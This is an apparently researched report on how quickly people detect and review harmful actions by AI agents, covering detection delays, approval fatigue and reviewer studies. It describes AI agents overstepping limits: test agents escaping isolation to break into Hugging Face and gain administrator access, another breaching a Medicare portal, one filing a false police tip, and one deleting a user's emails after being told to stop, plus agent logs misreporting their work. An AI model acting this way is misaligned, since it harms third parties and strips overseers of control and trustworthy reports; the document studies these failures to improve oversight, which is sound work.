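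A different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same sensor fault the evening before the crash. They began pulling back on the column within 2 to 3 seconds, so the assumption was roughly right about their first reaction. But MCAS activated 12 times over 3 minutes and 40 seconds before they understood the problem well enough to stop it. The captain cut the power to the stabiliser motor, restored it, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut the power again. He had found the faulty part by experiment, and the crew turned the stabiliser wheel by hand for the rest of the flight.

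The next crew never identified the problem. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer without telling him how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer corrected too little, and the force needed on the column rose to 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that regulations allow.

In principle, the pilots could have worked out what MCAS was doing from what they could see and feel, but they needed to know the rules it followed, and nobody had told them. Some of what they knew about older 737s could also mislead them. On those aircraft, pulling back on the column stops the stabiliser from moving the nose down, but Boeing had designed MCAS to disable this protection while active. MCAS also paused between movements, so it did not resemble the continuous stabiliser runaway described in the existing procedure.

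KNKT attributed the crash only partly to hidden automation. The first officer was slow to find the right checklist, and his training records showed earlier difficulty handling aircraft. The two pilots also coordinated poorly. But the crew who survived had largely the same instruments, and their delay shows how long even a competent crew could take to respond when the system had not been explained to them.

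The Ethiopian crew had more information than the Lion Air crew, but their aircraft still crashed. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered that the flight manual describe the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and tell pilots to cut the power to the stabiliser motor. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. By then the stabiliser was holding the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on their columns to stay level. The data suggest that the motor had power again about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS moved the stabiliser once more, and the aircraft dived. The NTSB did not analyse the pilots' actions in its report, so the report does not explain why they might have restored the power. The sequence shows that a crew can identify the right switch and still have an aircraft that is very hard to control.

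### What computer-security staff can see

Computer-security staff cannot observe a network directly. They install programs that send them records and alerts, and they work out what happened from those. If a company has 500 computers and has installed such a program on 480 of them, an intruder on one of the other 20 may cause no alert, and the staff's screens will then look normal. The screens will also look normal if one of the 480 programs has crashed, unless each program regularly sends a signal to confirm that it is working.

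Adding more instruments helps only up to a point. In *Cyber C2*, Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trace the difficulty of observing computer networks to three properties: networks have enormous variety, people can change them easily, and information moves through them very quickly. A computer with 20 on-off settings has about a million possible configurations, and a pair of them has about a trillion. Security teams rarely find a network set up exactly as intended, and it may change while they study it. Salmond and colleagues argue that people lack the mental capacity to take in the whole network, and that machines can collect and summarise only a small part of it, which leaves intruders able to hide in the rest.

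According to Salmond and colleagues, overseers can improve their oversight by acquiring better tools, knowledge and procedures, or by making what they oversee simpler and more predictable. A company does the second when it gives an agent access to one database instead of its whole network. The paper is a conceptual argument by Australian defence scientists, and it does not measure how much security staff miss. It also concerns military operations across all of cyberspace, which are much harder to oversee than a firm with 20 identical laptops.

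### An agent's account of its own work

The overseer of an AI agent often relies on the agent's own summary. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a short summary of many steps can leave out the decisive one. The agent may also produce the explanation and the checks that people use to judge its work.

An agent's report of its own actions can mislead an overseer even when the agent does not intend to deceive. Suppose an agent merges duplicate customer records and reports 1,200 merges. Forty of those merges combined the records of different people with the same name. The agent believes they were duplicates, so it counts them as duplicates in its report, and the overseer has no reason to doubt it. A separate record kept by the database would show that the 40 pairs had different dates of birth.

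A model asked to check its own work may repeat its mistake, and a human reviewer who reads only the model's summary is no more likely to catch it. Bollinger and colleagues recommend comparing an AI system's reports to its operators with its actions. They consider this only moderately feasible because it requires a record of those actions that does not come from the system itself.

### Whether logging solves the problem

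One could reasonably object that online activity should be easier to observe than physical activity. Everything an agent does on a computer passes through software, which can record it exactly and with little overhead. No camera could record a fruit-picking robot's day as precisely. If an agent can act only through a fixed set of tools, a single recorder between the agent and its tools can capture every request.

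This is an advantage, but someone has to install the recorder beforehand, in the right place, and choose what it stores. The travel agency's recorder would capture the request to the hotel but miss the cancelled taxi. Recording everything can expose customers' private data and employees' activities to people who don't need to see them.

People then have to interpret what the recorder stored. A log may record that an agent sent a message but not whose request authorised it to contact the recipient. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring or activity traces, but only 6 clearly described a check before a consequential action, and only 4 an independent check of the agent's work. The figures come mainly from one person's coding of a hand-picked sample, and the systems may have safeguards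 that the documents leave out. They are better evidence of what developers and researchers choose to publish than of how companies run their agents.

On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the aircraft's flight recorder stored the readings of both angle-of-attack sensors, which disagreed throughout the flight. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude messages but did not mention that the control column had been shaking or that he had cut the power to the stabiliser motor. An engineer followed the troubleshooting procedure for the altitude message, which did not require him to compare the angle-of-attack readings. He flushed part of the air-pressure system and released the aircraft for its next flight.

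## How long harmful online actions go unnoticed

A record like the one on the Lion Air aircraft helps only once someone examines it, and with online actions that can take months. The detection delay is the time from an action to the moment when someone able to respond knows of it and knows which system did it. It has five parts:

detection delay = recording + flagging + reading + attribution + contact

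Suppose a hotel chain's AI agent emails a guest list to the wrong company at noon on Monday. The mail server records the message at once. At midnight, a program that scans the day's messages flags it as suspicious. An analyst reads the alert at nine on Tuesday morning and takes three hours to work out which of the chain's agents sent the email. She isn't authorized to switch that agent off, and needs another two hours to reach the manager who is. By then the agent has had 26 hours in which it could have repeated the mistake.

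Dividing the delay into parts shows where the process could be faster. If the analyst worked twice as fast, she would save an hour and a half. If the program scanned messages every ten minutes, she could see the alert on Monday afternoon, which would save most of a day. But if the server kept no record of the email, none of the later steps could begin.

### Why speed and delay multiply

When a system keeps making the same mistake, a simple product gives the damage it does before anyone responds:

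harmful actions = harmful actions per hour × hours of delay

Suppose a clerk misreads an instruction and deletes a valid customer account every five minutes. If nobody notices for two 40-hour weeks, the clerk deletes 960 accounts. An agent that deletes one account a second would delete 960 in 16 minutes and 288,000 in 80 hours. To limit the agent to the same damage as the clerk, the company would have to detect the error within 16 minutes instead of 80 hours.

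The product is only a rough guide. The agent may run out of accounts to delete. A single action, such as publishing a password, may do most of the damage at once. Harm can also grow faster than the product, because an intruder who steals one password may use it to reach a system that holds a hundred more.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet.

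OpenAI had several warnings before the intrusion. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages without permission and that forbidden internet access had occurred. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes two later alerts. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to the security test, but they advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that the agents had also gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The response leaders did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

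In these early episodes, OpenAI's tools flagged the activity, and staff read the alerts but misjudged how serious the activity was. What one team knew did not reach the people in charge. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this. It concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and writes in a blog post of the same day that they "should have".

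The intrusion and its discovery then ran as follows:

- *9 July:* The agents took the first action that Hugging Face later recovered, at 02:28 UTC.
- *11 July:* The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that run its public service.
- *13 July:* Hugging Face cut off their access.
- *16 July:* Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- *17 July:* OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
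- *19 July:* A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems.
- *20 July:* OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face.
- *21 July:* OpenAI disclosed its role publicly.

Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers the period up to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The daily totals add up to 17,613 actions, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The average rate was therefore:

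17,613 actions ÷ 107.8 hours = about 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds

The true rate was probably higher, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered. Many agents were also working at once. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research identified about 700 that took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But the number of actions overstates the damage, because most of them failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

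Nine reviewers, spending three minutes on each recovered action, could have kept up with the average rate, although bursts would have left them with a backlog. Two days passed between the first recovered action and the entry into Hugging Face's production systems, so someone at OpenAI who knew what the agents were doing would have had plenty of time to stop the test. The main problem was that nobody there was watching the agents closely enough, although their speed and number made them harder to watch.

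### What each company could see

OpenAI had records of its agents' activity and later gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Before the incident, OpenAI used software to monitor such reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. The company says that the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

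The volume of data may also have made the agents harder to follow. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times and based largely on unnamed sources, says that OpenAI often runs several tests in parallel. Four people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that the tests run so fast and produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. Another source described earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, but Reuters could not establish a link to the July intrusion.

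An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies", but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were. OpenAI's technical report later supported the main claim, that the company had not recognised its agents' role until after Hugging Face's disclosure. The claim that employees struggled with the data still comes only from the unnamed sources.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses an AI model to sort through security data, and that a combination of signals revealed the attack. The attacking agents had moved through its systems over a weekend and were inside for about two and a half days in all. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which it says took hours instead of the usual days. The first models it tried refused much of the work because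 their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to a model running on its own computers.

Hugging Face could lock the agents out without knowing who ran them, but only OpenAI could shut them down. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster. That activity triggered the alert that OpenAI received on 19 July. If the agents had stopped after Hugging Face locked them out, there would have been no such alert, and OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover its role.

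Each company held part of the evidence. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face knew which credentials the intruder had stolen, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the two companies finally compared their findings when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so because of the attack.

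OpenAI detected the activity about 11 days after the first recovered action and 9 days after the entry into Hugging Face's production systems. The delay ended when the source of the activity was identified. Warning the affected company added almost no time, since OpenAI confirmed the link by speaking to that same company.

The sources disagree on a few dates. OpenAI dates the start of the events to 8 July, when its agents regained internet access, a day before the first action Hugging Face recovered. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other sources told Reuters that the companies first communicated about the intrusion on or around 20 July. OpenAI, however, reports an enquiry on 17 July, and Willison's timeline puts it on the 16th. Wolf may not have counted a routine question from a customer.

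A bigger weakness in the evidence is that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review did not cover the May and June warnings or the response after 16 July. OpenAI's own account of those periods is the fullest.

### The Medicare portal and other cases

Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and messages released by a government minister. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had viewed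 patient-level records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past agent runs. The company waited another 29 days before it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It sent the email to an address for tips from the public at 2.42 am on 10 September. The agency's security team opened it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

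Services Australia learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. More than a third of that time passed after OpenAI had documented the breach, so better monitoring would not have shortened that part of the delay. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to establish more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thinks it is better to tell those affected as soon as possible, even with partial information.

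The agent was active on the portal only briefly, so its actions did not accumulate during those 84 days. The delay was still risky because the weakness remained open and someone else could have used it.

The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes two less serious cases with long gaps. In one, on 18 July, an Anthropic model practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October but may have discovered it earlier.

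In the other case, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found signs that agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The lab told the Canadian government on 28 September. The activity resembled that of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently attribute it to them. Under the definition used here, the detection delay had still not ended, because nobody had confirmed which system was responsible.

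Delays can be much shorter. In September, a model in an OpenAI training run reached the internet without permission. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company's expanded monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. At the average rate of the July intrusion, 18 minutes allows about 49 actions. Attribution was also easier because the monitor covered a particular training run, so OpenAI did not have to trace an unknown intruder to its source.

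| Case (2026) | Harmful action | Developer knew | Affected organisation knew | Delay from first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | 20 July | By 13 July | About 11 days for OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September | 84 days for Services Australia |
| Philadelphia police website | 18 July | By 9 October | Not reported | At most 83 days for Anthropic |
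| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Not confirmed | Told on 28 September | At least 123 days |
| OpenAI training run | September | Within about 18 minutes | None named | About 18 minutes |

These cases are weak evidence of how often the agents that companies sell to customers cause harm, because the Hugging Face and Medicare agents both ran without the usual safeguards. When OpenAI later ran the same security test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also warns against estimating a general rate from one unusual test. The missing safeguards do not excuse the delay in noticing the harm, because a developer that has to switch off a model's refusals to measure its abilities can still monitor its actions.

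### How long human intruders go unnoticed

Security firms have measured a similar delay for human intruders for years. They call it dwell time, which Reed (2023) describes as how long an attacker has been inside a victim's systems when someone detects the intrusion. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a global median of 14 days for the incidents that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. In 52% of the investigations, the victims first detected the intrusion themselves. In the rest, they learned of it from someone else, as Services Australia did.

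Dwell time ends when the victim detects an intruder, even if nobody knows who it is. The comparable figure for Hugging Face is therefore the two and a half days that the agents spent inside its systems, not the 11 days that OpenAI took to identify them. Hugging Face did much better than the median of 14 days for human intruders. If a company took 14 days to detect agents working at the same average rate, they could take about 55,000 actions before being noticed.

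Mandiant attributes the rise in the median largely to intruders who hide in routers and other equipment at the edge of a network. This equipment often lacks standard monitoring, and some intruders stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, they may have no record of how it got in. If an organisation with that policy learned of a breach after 84 days, as Services Australia did, it would have only six days to save the earliest evidence.

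### Incidents that nobody has found

The table includes only cases that were discovered, which makes the delays look shorter than they are. If agents caused ten incidents, and investigators discovered five after ten days each but never discovered the other five, a list of known cases would show a typical delay of ten days. Mandiant's median has the same limitation, because the firm cannot investigate an intrusion that nobody has noticed.

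Recent incidents also make delays look shorter than they are. A list published in October can include only the September incidents that were discovered within weeks, so it misses those that take longer to discover. OpenAI's 18-minute response may well reflect better monitoring, but one quick discovery cannot show that delays in general have fallen.

The number of known cases also depends on how hard developers look. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and said it was spending over $500,000 a day on using AI models to help search about 50 petabytes of data for more. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it was not aware of any incidents involving its models and Australian government websites. That is only as reassuring as Anthropic's search was thorough, because any affected agencies might not have noticed. Kwon agreed that Services Australia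 might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email.

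## Approving and reviewing what AI agents do

A person who approves an agent's actions in advance, or checks its work soon afterwards, could catch a mistake long before an outsider reports it, but only if they recognise it. In recent experiments, reviewers often missed mistakes, and many were confident that they had checked well.

### The argument for a human in the loop

The case for human approval rests on four premises:

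1. The reviewer sees the facts that show whether an action is harmful.
2. The reviewer understands what those facts mean.
3. The reviewer has enough time to judge.
4. The reviewer can change what happens.

If all four premises are true, a reviewer who wants to prevent harm will stop a harmful action. The premises largely overlap with the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Suppose an agent asks to pay a customer's refund into a new bank account. The clerk reviewing the request has to see that someone changed the account yesterday and realise that this may be fraud. The clerk also needs enough time to think and a "refuse" button that works.

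All four premises have to hold at once. If each held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in about 66% of cases (0.9⁴), and the reviewer would miss about a third of harmful actions. The argument also assumes that the reviewer keeps paying attention.

### What reviewers see and understand

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six small tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and contained a hidden error but passed the checks in the other two. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent.

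They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the error in place, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| What the participant did | Hidden errors |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Ran only general checks, such as repeating the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a different fault | 5 |
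| Produced evidence of the error but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error | 28 |

One task called for a program that added up a member's charges and subtracted any refunds. The agent's program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might not have revealed this. But a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have expected a balance of zero and seen the full charge.

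In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never obtained the key fact, although the tools to get it were on the screen. In five others, the participant had the evidence but did not understand it. Participants did at least one check beyond the required one in 65 of the 71 tasks, so a manager who counted checks would have thought the reviews thorough. Participants fixed 39% of the hidden errors overall, but that rate would not carry over to other work because it depended heavily on the task, ranging from 8% in the hardest to 75% in the easiest.

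On longer jobs, the fact a reviewer needs may already be in the agent's record. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to examine 95 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. This suggests that an independent reader could catch many failures early, but Wang and colleagues did not test human readers. They also left out seven records of more than 200,000 characters (roughly 35,000 words of ordinary English, or more than two hours of reading) because they thought nobody could read one in a single pass.

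Sometimes the record itself is wrong. For Microsoft Research, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 participants each. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its steps as text and screenshots. In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser. Leaving aside attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got these results:

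- *Adding a pizza to an online basket:* 1 wrong result in 9 attempts.
- *Collecting tuna recipes from a website:* 5 wrong results in 10 attempts.
- *Comparing annual passes with daily tickets at an aquarium:* 10 wrong results in 12 attempts.

In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the basket, but the browser showed two. The participant believed the log. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The study had no group of agents working alone, so it cannot show how many errors the participants prevented.

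### Time to judge and power to intervene

Reviewers do not always use the time they have. Dissanayake and colleagues let participants decide when they had finished. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time fixing the error, but many participants stopped early because they thought the code was right.

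People also decided quickly in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 people had to allow or refuse every action, which took them an average of 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action.

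Their review still did some good, since they allowed 94% of the necessary actions but only 40% of the excessive ones. Some of that 40% may have been deliberate, since 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. That explanation is less convincing for the 12 who let it read private messages, but the messages were imaginary, and people might take more care with their own.

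Short approval times matter more when lives depend on the decision. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants for possible air strikes. Their report relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, who said that the officer approving a strike often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

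The military disputed the report, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that its information systems are only tools for analysts, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The public evidence does not settle the dispute, and both accounts could be partly right, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. If the officers' account is accurate, they had time to check one or two facts about a person but not the intelligence behind the recommendation.

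A reviewer who reaches the right decision also needs a way to enforce it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the agent to read, and no separate software blocked the deletions until she approved them.

Even an approval step that works can give users too few choices. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, instead of only accepting or rejecting its proposal. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend distinguishing the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. Suppose a user wants to keep a folder and refuses a command that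 would delete it. If the agent treats the refusal as applying only to that command, it may look for another way to delete the folder.

### Why reviewers stop paying attention

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", one of which helps explain why control-room operators lack practice. The better a machine performs, the less often its operators use the skills they need for the rare, difficult cases left to them.

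Dissanayake and colleagues' results fit part of this account. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Reviewing code therefore seems to require programming skill, which people may lose if an agent writes all their code. One interviewee said this was already happening to them. The experiment did not follow anyone over time, so it cannot show a decline.

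*Declining vigilance* is the loss of attention during a long watch for something rare. Bainbridge cited experiments that found even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive to a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Reviewers of AI agents may relax sooner. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed one task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at best.

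*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, participants judged finished answers from Magentic-UI and could use the web to check them. The published accuracy figures imply that, with the ordinary display, participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers and rejected only 2 of 24 correct ones. These mistakes leaned heavily towards trusting the agent, but they should have been more evenly divided if the questions had simply been hard.

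*Approval fatigue* sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges this problem in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asked before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%.

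A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer will approve 97 out of 100 requests if 97 are harmless. The share of dangerous requests that people approve is a more useful measure. Hyrax, a website that reported on the change to Claude Code, describes a test in which people saw 1,053 dangerous commands and blocked 143, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but not why they missed about 83% at the start, when they may not have recognised the danger. These figures are second-hand. Anthropic also had an interest in the result of its own comparison, which it published while promoting an automated alternative to human approval.

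Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said that they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which cancelled out the time the agent was supposed to save. People probably overstate their diligence in such surveys, so the true share of careful readers may be lower.

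Many users stop requiring approval for some actions. The Decoder, reporting on another Anthropic study, writes that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu found a similar preference among the developers they interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), who did little monitoring in real time and mostly reviewed the work afterwards. The developers also exercised some control beforehand by configuring the agent and agreeing a plan with it.

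Rationing attention can be sensible. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents said they check requests more closely when an agent asks to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. But a harmful action that looks routine will get the least scrutiny.

### Displays designed for finding errors

If reviewers overlook errors because the record is too long, a better summary might help. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand and asked participants whether the agent's finished answers were correct. The *flowchart* showed the sequence of steps. The *citation* design explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The *specification* design focused on the outcome, listing the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

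| Design | Wrong answers recognised | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that an agent visited sensible websites in a sensible order without showing that it misread a price on one of them. Several participants valued the list of assumptions, where they could see, for example, that the agent had priced a museum membership without guests. But each design was tested with different questions, so some of the gap between designs may be due to easier questions. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study and already knew the system.

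For the third study, the researchers recruited 12 new people and built a display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the full record. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers reported the results as effect sizes. An effect size expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of how much individual results usually vary. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary display and 230 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds:

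(230 − 271) ÷ 62 = about −0.66

A small correction for sample size gives −0.65. The minus sign means the new display was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
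| Time for all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

A confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. With so few people, one unusually slow or careful participant can shift an average, so the intervals are wide. The intervals for time include zero, so the new display may not have saved any time. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. Only the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

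Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display, compared with 35 with the old one, because they rejected two fewer correct answers. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one did not help them catch more errors, and it made them more confident when they missed one.

The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to this. A requirement got a tick whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if it had not. Ticks based on an independent check might work better, but the researchers did not test this. Participants could also look up the answers on the web, which may have made the difference between the two displays look smaller than it would be in everyday use.

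### Friction, rotation and practice

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that developers and employers should design for the overseer's limits as carefully as for the agent's abilities. They want developers to add friction at strategic points and build displays that help people regain their awareness of what the agent is doing. They want employers to train reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotate them to protect their attention, and preserve their skills, possibly through regular practice without the agent. They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train models on users' approvals, careless approvals teach the models that poor actions are acceptable.

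This position paper argues from earlier research and does not test its proposals. Friction has the best support. Dissanayake and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who found that making people think for themselves before they accept AI advice can reduce over-reliance on it. The experiment tested single recommendations, so it is unclear how well the method would work for someone reviewing a stream of requests from an agent. A comparable step for an agent might require the reviewer to say how many customers a deletion will affect before the "approve" button becomes active.

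Making a reviewer spend an extra 20 seconds on each of 100 requests a day adds 33 minutes of work. Limiting the extra time to the five riskiest requests adds less than two minutes, but someone has to know which five they are.

In Yan's experiment, sending people fewer requests did not make them more careful. One group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. On average they faced 11 requests instead of 18, but they approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every request. That comparison is slightly uneven, because people who had banned a kind of action never saw those requests. Even with the automatic refusals included, the rule-writers stopped 40% of excessive actions, compared with 60% in the other group.

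Showing reviewers their past mistakes looks more promising. Halfway through Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants saw how their first three programs had performed. The share of hidden errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but they aimed them better and interpreted the results better. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the improvement. An employer could try something similar by planting harmless errors in an agent's work and telling reviewers which ones they missed.

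More thorough reviews need more people. The company with 200 agents and 60 cases an hour needed four reviewers at 3 minutes a case. If each case took 10.8 minutes, as the successful coding tasks did, it would need 15 reviewers to keep the same spare capacity. Rotating reviewers also takes time, because each new reviewer has to catch up. If reviewers changed every half hour and each handover took three minutes, handovers would take up a tenth of the working time. Having reviewers work without the agent for half a day every two weeks would take up 5%. None of these studies measured whether rotation or practice working without the agent makes people better at overseeing agents, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

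Reviewing an agent's plan could take less work than reviewing its actions, because one decision covers many steps. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changing more often. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 48 people preferred to confirm at points during a task instead of only at the end, although this preference does not show that they caught more errors. Approving plans also has a weakness, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi identify from the interviews with developers. Some developers assume the agent will follow its plan, but it can depart from the plan unless something else prevents it.

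## Limits and permissions set in advance

Before an agent starts, when there is time to think, a person can decide which actions to allow. A separate program can then refuse any other action within milliseconds, even when nobody is watching.

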